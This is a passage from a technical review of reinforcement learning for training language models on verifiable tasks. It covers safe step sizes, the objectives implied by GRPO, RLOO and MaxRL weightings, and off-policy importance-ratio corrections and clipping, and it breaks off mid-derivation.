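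Training on a prompt therefore stalls if the model never solves it. At a pass rate of one in a million, practically every group contains only incorrect traces, so its weights are all zero, with or without a group baseline. Giving failures a reward of −1 without a baseline would produce updates, and the exact average over incorrect traces does point towards the correct ones. However, this average's size is proportional to $p$, while the noise from $N$ traces shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$. It would take roughly $1/p^2$, or a trillion, failed traces to detect this direction, though a million attempts would produce one success on average. Making one wrong answer less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. The model can still learn to solve such a prompt by training on others, because the same parameters are used for all prompts. The bound on improvement does not rule this out,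 since it covers only steps along a prompt's own gradient.

### How large a step is safe

Suk and Duan, whose earlier example showed that steps can be too large even in a good direction, also work out how the safe size depends on the pass rate and the length of the trace. They describe an update by its direction, a vector $w$ of length 1, and its size $\eta$. Its alignment, $a = w \cdot (g_+ - g_-)$, is the component of the gradient gap in that direction. If no trace's score is longer than $G$, and the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in $\theta$, then for small enough steps

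$$\left|\,\text{change in } \log\frac{p}{1-p} - a\,\eta\,\right| \le (L + 8G^2)\,\eta^2.$$

The right-hand side limits how far the result can deviate from the first-order progress, $a\eta$. In the two-method problem, the predicted and actual gains in log-odds from one REINFORCE update with a learning rate of 1 are both 0.126.

If $\eta$ is at most $a/\left(2(L + 8G^2)\right)$, the error is no more than half the progress, so the log-odds must rise by at least $a\eta/2$. Adding up $a\eta$ over all updates gives the cumulative alignment, $M$, and a guarantee for the final pass rate in terms of the initial one, $p_0$:

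$$p \ge \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,e^{-M/2}}.$$

This is a logistic curve. Starting from 1%, $M = 9.2$ guarantees a pass rate of 50%, and another 9.2 guarantees 99%. With a fixed learning rate, ordinary REINFORCE moves along this curve unevenly. Its step size is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so for the same gap, the log-odds rise about 25 times more slowly at a pass rate of 1% than at 50%.

The limit on the step size, which Suk and Duan call a sharp threshold above which performance collapses, is sharp only in how it scales. Their example of a collapse needs steps of at least $60a/(L+G^2)$, several hundred times the size they prove safe, and they say the constants are not exact. Between these two sizes, the outcome depends on the problem.

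For long traces, it can matter whether we treat the trace as a single unit. If the score of each token has length at most $G_{\text{tok}}$, the score of a trace with $T$ tokens could have length $T\,G_{\text{tok}}$. The bound above uses the square of this length, so the safe step size would shrink like $1/T^2$. But each token's score has mean zero given the text so far, so the sum behaves like a random walk, and its mean squared length grows only in proportion to $T$. Suk and Duan use this to show that a step size of order $1/T$ is small enough. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens then requires steps about 10 times smaller, while the whole-trace bound would require steps 100 times smaller. They also construct a token-level problem in which larger steps drive the pass rate to zero, so the $1/T$ scaling can't be improved in the worst case. The calculation holds the gap fixed, although longer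 traces may also have a larger gap.

In simplified form, the safe step is proportional to $a(1-p)/T$. Suk and Duan compare this with what two common methods do:

| | Effective step size, relative to the gap |
|---|---|
| Safe step, simplified | $(1-p)/T$ |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/T$ |
| REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO | $p(1-p)$ |

The version of GRPO that Suk and Duan analyze divides each trace's contribution by its length, which gives it the right dependence on $T$. This may be why practitioners find that such normalization stabilizes training. REINFORCE has no such factor, so it needs a lower learning rate for longer traces. Near a pass rate of 1, however, only REINFORCE scales correctly. At 99%, GRPO's factor is 0.1, ten times the safe value of 0.01. Suk and Duan hypothesize that this could explain why training often levels off below 100%.

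Their simulations partly support the theory. In a bandit with 100 arms, only one of which gave a reward, exact REINFORCE updates followed the predicted relation between cumulative alignment and pass rate. They then simulated a 100-arm contextual bandit in which each update used one training context but changed parameters shared by all contexts. The 500 test contexts split into those that improved quickly and those that never did or that collapsed towards zero without recovering. Contexts whose alignment was similar to that of the training contexts improved faster.

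Suk and Duan attribute the failures to overshooting. If an update is nearly perpendicular to a context's gradient gap, the first-order gain is close to zero and even a modest step can be too large. This is plausible, but the simulation used only one step size, 0.1, so it doesn't show that smaller steps would have prevented the failures.

Suk and Duan also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, separately on three mathematics datasets. Each run took between 733 and 3,000 updates, with four prompts per update and four traces per prompt. Accuracy on held-out problems rose with cumulative alignment along a curve similar to the predicted one. This is weak evidence for the theory, because cumulative alignment cannot fall, by definition, and accuracy also tends to rise during a successful run. They report no comparison of different learning rates on the same dataset, and the trace limit was 256 tokens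 for one dataset and 2,048 for the other two. The collapse above a certain step size and the $1/T$ rule therefore remain untested on language models, and the traces were much shorter than the 10,000-token traces for which the rule would matter most.

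## Reweighting prompts by pass rate

Instead of $J$, the average pass rate, many training methods actually maximize a different average, $\mathbb{E}_x[h(p_\theta(x))]$, for some increasing function $h$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(p_\theta(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h'(p_\theta(x))\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Each prompt's gradient gets a weight of $h'(p)$, the slope of $h$ at the current pass rate. If $h$ is steepest near zero, hard prompts get more weight. For a single prompt, the weight changes only the length of the step, but with many prompts it can also change the direction, because the update sums gradients that may point different ways.

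### From weights on traces to an objective

Developers usually choose a rule for weighting traces, typically to reduce noise, and rarely choose $h$ directly. Davis and Recht show how to work out which $h$ the rule implies. Their argument covers rules in which a trace's weight depends only on its own reward and on $m$, the number of correct traces among the other $N-1$ in its group. This weight is $w^+_m$ for a correct trace and $w^-_m$ for an incorrect one.

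Suppose first that $m$ is fixed. The trace is independent of the others, so it is still correct with probability $p$, and its average contribution to the update is

$$p\,w^+_m\,g_+ + (1-p)\,w^-_m\,g_- = (w^+_m - w^-_m)\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

This uses the earlier results $p\,g_+ = \nabla_\theta\, p$ and $(1-p)\,g_- = -\nabla_\theta\, p$. Only the difference between the two weights matters. In practice $m$ varies from group to group according to a binomial distribution, and averaging over it gives

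$$h'(p) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} (w^+_m - w^-_m)\binom{N-1}{m}p^m(1-p)^{N-1-m}.$$

Plain REINFORCE has weights of 1 and 0. The difference is always 1, so $h'(p) = 1$ and $h$ is the identity. RLOO subtracts $m/(N-1)$ from both weights, which leaves the difference unchanged.

Another rule averages the scores of the correct traces only, and skips the prompt if there are none. A correct trace then has a weight of $N/(m+1)$ and an incorrect one has a weight of 0. Since $\frac{N}{m+1}\binom{N-1}{m} = \binom{N}{m+1}$, the sum is the probability of at least one success, divided by $p$:

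$$h'(p) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j} = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

For large groups this approaches $1/p$, the slope of $\log p$.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group is large enough for its mean to equal $p$, a correct trace has weight $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an incorrect one has weight $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The difference is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* reached the same result independently, and notes that statisticians apply this function to estimated proportions so that the variance is roughly the same whatever the true proportion. Whether that property makes training more stable is an open question.

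| Method | $h(p)$ | $h'(p)$ | $p$ = 0.05 | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large group | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Logarithm | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Average over successes, 16 traces | close to $\log p$ | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 11.2 | 2 | 1.1 |

Changing the learning rate can offset a factor common to all the weights in a row, so only the ratios within a row matter. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets the same weight as one with a pass rate of 0.5 under REINFORCE, 2.3 times as much under GRPO and 10 times as much under the logarithm. GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves.

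The values for GRPO are limits. With 16 traces, the difference between the two weights never exceeds $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and the exact sum is 3.3 at a pass rate of 0.05. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The larger this constant, the closer GRPO's objective comes to the plain pass rate.

Other descriptions, in which GRPO neglects hard prompts, use a different scale. They measure the weight on the gradient gap, $g_+ - g_-$, rather than on $\nabla_\theta\, p$, which already contains a factor of $p(1-p)$. On the gradient-gap scale, REINFORCE gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 a weight of 0.05 and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 a weight of 0.25. GRPO gives them 0.22 and 0.5, and the logarithm gives them 0.95 and 0.5. GRPO therefore neglects hard prompts less than REINFORCE does, but only the logarithm gives the harder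 prompt more weight.

### Learning from successes only

As shown earlier, sampling until a fixed number of traces are correct and training only on those maximizes exactly the logarithm of the pass rate. Davis and Recht observe that ordinary supervised learning is a special case. Sampling until the model writes the labelled answer, then updating on it, would maximize the usual log-likelihood. This is impractical when the pass rate is low. At a pass rate of 0.001, each correct trace takes 1,000 attempts on average.

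*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method called MaxRL that keeps the group size fixed and accepts an approximation. It starts from a standard series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

The second formula follows because $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. REINFORCE keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most for hard prompts, where a single attempt rarely succeeds but one of many might. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives a weight of

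$$1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{T-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

With $T = N$, this is the weight that comes from averaging over successes, so the MaxRL estimator is the one that Davis and Recht analyze. It adds up the scores of the correct traces and divides by the number of successes, $K$, whereas REINFORCE divides by $N$. The weights match because the average is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta \log p$ when there is at least one success, and the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$.

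Sampling more traces per prompt only reduces the noise with REINFORCE, but with MaxRL it also changes the objective. At a pass rate of 0.05, the weight is 3.7 with four traces, 11.2 with 16 and almost 20 with 128. The weight can never exceed $N$, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 gets a weight of about 16 from a group of 16, far below its weight of 1,000 under the logarithm.

The practical version also subtracts a baseline, which makes each trace's weight $(R_i - \bar R)/\bar R$. With one success in a group of four, the correct trace has a weight of 3 and each incorrect trace −1, compared with 1.7 and −0.6 under GRPO. MaxRL skips groups in which every trace fails, but the baseline term averages to zero only if those groups are included. Skipping them removes the last term of the series, leaving $N-1$ terms, and lowers the weight at a pass rate of 0.05 from 11.2 to 10.7.

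The case for the logarithm rests partly on an analogy with supervised learning, where classifiers are trained to maximize the log-probability of the correct label. If we treat the final answer as the label and the reasoning as a hidden variable, the pass rate is the probability of that label, and $\log p$ is its log-likelihood. On this view, people maximize the average pass rate only because they can't differentiate through sampling. Davis and Recht find the likelihood interpretation natural only when there is a single correct answer. A mathematics problem usually has one, up to notation, but a programming task has many acceptable programs. Even where the analogy holds, it doesn't establish that the logarithm trains better reasoning models, so the evidence for that has to come mainly from experiments.

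### The MaxRL experiments

The MaxRL team first tested the method on image classification, where the exact log-likelihood is available for comparison. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet dataset from scratch. In the reinforcement learning runs, the network sampled a class and received a reward of 1 if it was right. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL performed about as well as exact maximum likelihood. GRPO improved but did worse than MaxRL, and REINFORCE barely learned, with pass rates still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

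REINFORCE may have failed largely because its steps were too small. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes gives every image a pass rate of about 0.001. All images then have about the same weight under any $h$, so at first the main effect of using the logarithm instead of the identity is to make the whole update up to 1,000 times larger. The team tried learning rates up to 1.0, only ten times the 0.1 it used for the reported runs.

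In the second test, a language model with 3 million parameters, trained briefly on worked solutions, learned to find paths through a million different 17 × 17 mazes. After 9,000 updates with 256 mazes each, MaxRL with four traces per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. A longer run that used less compute, with 32 mazes per update, compared more methods, including PKPO, which maximizes pass@16 directly.

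For the third test, the team trained SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, on GSM8K for 50 epochs, with 128 traces per problem. The table gives the results of this test and the longer maze run as percentages of test problems.

| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
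| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL was slower and overtook them around epoch 30. During training, RLOO and GRPO drove most problems to a pass rate near 0 or near 1, while MaxRL kept pass rates broadly spread.

No method did best on the measure it maximized. RLOO targets pass@1 and had the lowest pass@1 on GSM8K. PKPO targets pass@16 and scored 53.6% on it, against 60.3% for MaxRL. The objective alone can't explain these results, so how each method optimizes its objective must matter too.

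The largest test compared MaxRL with GRPO on Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each run had 1,000 updates, with 16 traces for each of 256 mathematics problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens per trace. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar or better. At large $k$, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained base model's in seven of eight cases. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same coverage as MaxRL. That advantage is useful only when a verifier can pick out the correct attempt. With majority voting, which needs no verifier, the gains for the 4-billion-parameter model were smaller, from 72.4% to 74.0% on MATH-500 and from 7% to 14% on the harder BeyondAIME.

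*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also suggests that the method can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the base model and the GRPO model each solved 23, and the MaxRL model solved 27. Three of the 27 were problems that neither of the other models solved. The evidence for those three is weak, because the MaxRL model produced only 15 correct traces in 12,288 attempts at them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about 12 correct answers.

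### How much weight should hard prompts get?

Developers can also use other functions. For any smooth $h$, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* gives each trace a weight of $h'(\bar R)(R_i - \bar R)$. This takes one extra line in existing GRPO code, but it is accurate only for large groups because the group mean $\bar R$ is a noisy estimate of the pass rate. Davis and Recht's more careful alternative sets $w^+_m - w^-_m$ to $h'(m/(N-1))$. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ if $h$ is sufficiently smooth.

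The recipe also works in reverse, to interpret methods that developers found by trial and error. The developers of Kimi 1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate. Combining this sampling with GRPO maximizes $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The second term is largest at a pass rate of one half, so it acts as a regularizer that reduces the pressure to perfect easy problems. The sum is still highest at $p = 1$, but adding a large enough multiple of the entropy $H(p)$ to GRPO's objective would move the optimum below 1, and a model at that optimum would still make some errors.

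In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested when extra weight on hard prompts helps. One of their rules, Linear-R, uses the same weights as MaxRL except when every trace fails. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from 2.5% accuracy. All methods reached about 74% after 150 to 200 updates. RLOO and GRPO stopped improving there, while Linear-R and two similar rules continued to about 80%.

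A rule equivalent to maximizing the log-odds of success also stopped at 74%. It gives prompts with a pass rate of 0.05 a weight of 21, close to the logarithm's, but it gives easy prompts at 0.95 the same weight. This suggests that hard prompts need more weight relative to easy ones, not only relative to medium ones.

The benefit disappeared for models that could already reason. Heckel and colleagues trained a Llama model on MATH from a starting accuracy of 38%, and every method ended between 53% and 56%. A second model, already trained on reasoning traces, improved from about 40% to 55%, with no clear difference between methods. By step 90 of the MATH run, few problems still had pass rates just above zero, so the extra weight could have little effect.

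The MaxRL team reports that skipping prompts whose traces all fail works better. Heckel and colleagues found that, with one of their other rules, skipping them made training on the arithmetic puzzles less stable and lowered accuracy. Yet on GSM8K they skipped these prompts themselves for the first 50 to 100 updates, because otherwise failures would have dominated the gradient. For MaxRL, the choice adds or removes a single term of the series. With 16 traces and a low pass rate, that term is about a sixteenth of the expected gradient, so any large effect probably comes from noise.

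Heckel and colleagues also derive an optimal weighting from a simple model of one prompt, whose pass rate rises at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)\,h'(p)$. They fix the total weight, the integral of $h'$ between the initial and target pass rates, and minimize the time to reach the target. If time is measured in updates, the optimal weight is GRPO's. If it is measured in the traces needed to find successes, the optimal weight is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which is close to the logarithm's weight for hard prompts. This offers an explanation of why both GRPO's weight and the logarithm's are useful, but with only one prompt, $h'$ is just a learning-rate schedule, so the result doesn't determine how to divide an update between prompts.

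Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, addresses that question with a family of weights $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives REINFORCE, $\gamma = 1$ gives the log objective, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. As with MaxRL, a finite group gives an unbiased estimate of a truncated version. In a group of 16 with a single success, REINFORCE multiplies the successful trace's score by 1/16, and MaxRL multiplies it by 1, the same factor it applies to the average score in a group with 16 successes. With $\gamma = 2$ the factor for the single success is 8.5, so one lucky trace can dominate the batch. Zheng's variance formula shows that noise increases with $\gamma$, most of all at low pass rates.

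Zheng also argues that we should compare objectives at equal step length, because a heavier weighting otherwise gets credit for simply taking larger steps. In Zheng's simplified model, in which prompts don't share parameters, the immediate gain per unit of step length is

$$U = \frac{\sum_x v'(p_x)\,h'(p_x)\,\|\nabla_\theta\, p_x\|^2}{\sqrt{\sum_x h'(p_x)^2\,\|\nabla_\theta\, p_x\|^2}},$$

where $v$ is the measure we care about. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when $h'$ is proportional to $v'$. If the goal is the average pass rate on the training prompts, then $v' = 1$, and plain REINFORCE with exact gradients gives the best next step. Any advantage that MaxRL has in pass@1 must therefore build up over many steps, or come from step sizes, noise or generalization to new problems.

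### Why the choice can matter when the optimum is the same

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ over the identity. With a single question, every increasing $h$ defines the same problem. With many questions and a sufficiently expressive model, every increasing $h$ leads to the same optimum, where the model always answers every question correctly. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard losses for classifiers, neither of which is best for every task. They acknowledge that $h$ may affect the path of training.

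The MaxRL results don't contradict this, because those models never reached the shared optimum. After 50 epochs on GSM8K, the models trained with RLOO and GRPO still almost always failed on many of their own training problems. If a model can't solve every problem, improving on one prompt may mean getting worse at another, and $h$ determines which of these trades raise the objective. In the earlier example, two pass rates change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.0 and 0.1. This raises the average pass rate, which is REINFORCE's objective, and raises GRPO's objective from 1.57 to 1.89. But it lowers MaxRL's objective, the average logarithm, from −0.69 to −1.15. It also lowers the average pass@8, which is consistent with the much higher pass@k that MaxRL achieved.

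Stopping early has a similar effect even if the prompts don't compete. Suppose two prompts have separate parameters, one logit each, and start at pass rates of 0.3 and 0.01. With exact gradients and small steps, the harder prompt takes 30 times as long as the easier one to reach 0.5 under the identity, 11 times under GRPO's objective and four times under the logarithm. If training stops when the easier prompt reaches 0.5, the harder one has a pass rate of about 0.01 under the identity and 0.04 under the logarithm. Given enough time, both pass rates would approach 1 under all three objectives.

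This explanation fits the pattern of results. The differences were large for models with 3 million and 360 million parameters, which have little spare capacity, and for a model that began with almost no successes. They were small or absent in pass@1 for models that started with reasonable pass rates. But some of the gap may come from step length, as Zheng warns, because the MaxRL team used the same learning rate for every method in the maze runs, and the methods produce gradients of different sizes. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* also cites a study by Khatri and colleagues in which RLOO was competitive with GRPO, although the two have different objectives. Separating these explanations would require tuning the learning rate for each $h$ and repeating the comparison across model sizes and training lengths.

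## When the traces come from a different policy

The REINFORCE formula gives the gradient of the pass rate only if the traces come from the policy that the software differentiates. In practice, they usually come from a slightly different policy, which we call the sampler and write as $q$. Training on such traces is called off-policy training.

One cause is delay between sampling a trace and training on it. This happens when a developer makes several updates on one batch, or when an asynchronous system keeps sampling while the model trains. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that the delay is worst for long programming tasks, where some attempts finish in minutes and others take hours or days. A single trace can then contain tokens from several versions of the model.

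The policies can differ even when the parameters are identical, because most systems generate traces with an inference engine and compute gradients with a separate program, the trainer. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the sum. Marek and Ryabinin point out that in one 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and the inference engine often uses lower precision for speed. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts, amplify these differences because a small rounding error can change which experts the model uses.

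Sampling settings also change the policy. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the two-method problem, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of choosing method A from 0.25 to 0.10. The chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.94 after A and falls from 0.2 to 0.06 after B. The pass rate drops from 0.35 to 0.15 because the model chooses the worse method more often. Plain REINFORCE on these traces gives an average gradient estimate of 0.057 for $u$, the logit for choosing A, while the true gradient at temperature 1 is 0.1125. If the trainer applies the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities, the traces are on-policy again, but training then raises the pass rate at temperature 0.5.

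Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) stress that the inference engine must report the probabilities it sampled from, after top-p or any similar change (*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*). Otherwise a correction will use the wrong $q$.

### The ratio of the whole trace

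An exact correction multiplies and divides each term of the gradient by the sampler's probability:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[w(y)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The importance ratio, $w(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$, gives more weight to traces that the sampler writes too rarely. For the sampler at temperature 0.5, the ratios are:

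| Trace | Probability under the policy | Probability under the sampler | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, succeeds | 0.20 | 0.094 | 2.1 |
| A, fails | 0.05 | 0.006 | 8.5 |
| B, succeeds | 0.15 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
| B, fails | 0.60 | 0.847 | 0.7 |

With these weights, the average for $u$ is 0.1125 again.

According to Han and Hu, this requires a sampler that can generate every trace the policy can generate. Top-p sampling violates this requirement, and no weight can make up for a trace that is never sampled. If a cutoff removed method A, the exact ratios would give an average of −0.0375 for $u$, and training would make A even less likely.

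For long traces the ratio becomes unstable, because it is a product of one factor per token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the policy gives each of 5,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler did, the ratio for the whole trace is $1.001^{5000}$, or about 148. If each probability is 0.1% lower, the ratio is about 0.007. Li and colleagues used a sampler with 8-bit numbers. Its log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by only about 0.02 per token, but on long traces the differences added up to 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000.

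Random differences between the policies also reduce precision. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the whole trace's ratio $w$ has a variance of 4. Because the ratios average 1 under the sampler, most are small and a few are very large. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted traces that would give about the same precision. As a fraction of the batch, it is $1/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = e^{-4}$, so a batch of 512 traces has an effective sample size of about nine.

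### One ratio per token

Most systems therefore multiply each token's score by that token's ratio alone:

$$R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This corrects the choice of each token but not the text before it, which still comes from the sampler. Han and Hu show that the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of a different, surrogate objective. Let $h_t$ be the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens before position $t$. Let $V(h)$ be the sampler's probability of success from prefix $h$, and $Q(h, v)$ its probability of success if the next token is $v$. The surrogate is

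$$\hat J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t \left(\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)\, Q(h_t, v) - V(h_t)\right)\right].$$

For each prefix the sampler reaches, the surrogate measures how much the pass rate would change if the current policy chose the next token and the sampler chose all the others. It then adds up these changes as if they were independent.

In the two-method problem, suppose the traces come from the original policy, and updates have since raised the probability of choosing A from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability of success after B from 0.2 to 0.8. The surrogate gain is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ from the first change and $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$ from the second. Adding both to the original pass rate of 0.35 gives a predicted pass rate of 1.10, which is impossible. The true pass rate is 0.80. The prediction is too high because the surrogate still weights the second change by 0.75,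 although the model now uses B only a quarter of the time. If each probability had risen by only 0.01, the predicted gain would be 0.0135 and the actual gain 0.0134.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, reach the same conclusion by writing each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. The product of these ratios is $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ plus higher-order terms such as $\delta_1\delta_2$, and using token-level ratios amounts to dropping the higher-order terms. They justify this approximation when the two policies are close, but a small $\delta_t$ at every token isn't enough when the trace is long. If $\delta_t = 0.001$ at each of 5,000 tokens, the approximation gives 6 instead of 148.

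Numerical errors in the inference engine create a further problem. Han and Hu point out that a step that raises the surrogate, if small enough, gives a policy better than the sampler. But if the errors have made the sampler worse than the trainer's current policy, the new policy can be better than the sampler and still worse than the current policy.

Even single-token ratios can be too noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured them in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Their upper bound on the squared error of the gradient was more than 20 times as high with exact token ratios as without any correction. Tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratios' variance. Developers therefore often truncate the ratios, for example by replacing any value above 2 with 2, or mask (drop) tokens whose ratios fall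 outside a set range. Both methods reduce noise but add some bias.

### What clipping does

PPO's clipping stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a set percentage over its probability under a reference policy, usually the policy before the updates. In a trace with a negative weight, it also ignores a token whose probability has fallen too far. Clipping doesn't move the probability back, and updates from other tokens can still push it further.

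If the reference is the policy just before the updates, every ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first update, and the ratios don't reflect that the traces were already old. Li and colleagues found that PPO with this reference ended at 0% accuracy when the sampler was never refreshed. Marek and Ryabinin measured the ratio against the sampler itself and found that PPO still worked with an outdated sampler. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of reference.

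Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), clip whole traces instead, because they argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, $w(y)^{1/T}$, so a 5,000-token trace with a ratio of 1.001 at every token gets 1.001 rather than the product, 148. The clipping limits are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, so this trace would still be excluded from the update if it were correct. Their GRPO baseline clips token ratios at 0.2 below 1 and 0.27 above. GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but it trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to higher accuracy with the same compute.

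*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) argues that a token-level ratio can't correct a distribution from a single sampled token. This is too strong, because the correction only has to be right on average over many traces, and the token-level ratio does correct the choice of the next token on average. The geometric mean of the token ratios, which GSPO uses instead, isn't the exact ratio of anything in the derivation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO with and without this ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected because the ratio is so close to 1 that multiplying the gradient by it changes little. GSPO's benefit therefore probably comes from the clipping, which excludes traces whose ratio is too far from 1.

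GSPO is also less sensitive to changes in routing. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts their model used for the same trace. This makes token ratios fluctuate, but the probability of the whole trace is steadier. Their GRPO baseline needed routing replay, which records the experts used earlier and makes the model reuse them during the update.

### Adding a constant to the reward

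As shown earlier, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected on-policy gradient unchanged. Exact importance ratios preserve this property, since $\mathbb{E}_q[w\,s] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s] = 0$, where $s$ is the score of the trace. Han and Hu show that the property fails when $w$ is replaced with a modified ratio $f(w)$ that truncates it, masks it or clips it to a fixed range. Adding $c$ to the reward then changes the expected estimate by $c\,\mathbb{E}_q[f(w)\,s]$, which is generally not zero. Their formulas don't exactly cover PPO, whose rule also depends on the sign of the weight.

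For the sampler at temperature 0.5, truncating the whole-trace ratios at 2 gives an average of 0.115 for $u$, close to the true 0.1125. But the mean of $f(w)\,s$ is −0.026, so adding a constant to every reward changes the average estimate, even though it doesn't change the task. With rewards of 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the average estimate falls to 0.088, and with rewards of 10 and 11 it is −0.15, which would train the model to avoid the better method.

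Han and Hu's remedy is to define the target as a covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_q\left(R,\, f(w)\,s\right) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[R\,f(w)\,s\right] - \mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q\left[f(w)\,s\right].$$

Adding a constant to $R$ does not change a covariance, so in the example the result is 0.119 for all three pairs of rewards. This equals the true gradient if the ratios are exact or the two policies agree. Otherwise it is still biased, but the bias no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of reward values.

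With whole-trace ratios, as in the on-policy case, subtracting the group's mean reward is enough to estimate this covariance. Centring the weighted scores as well doesn't change the estimate, so there is no need to compute the exact mean score, which would require a sum over all possible traces.

Token-level ratios are different because the mean score depends on the prefix. At prefix $h$ it is

$$\bar s(h) = \sum_v q(v \mid h)\, f(r_v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid h),$$

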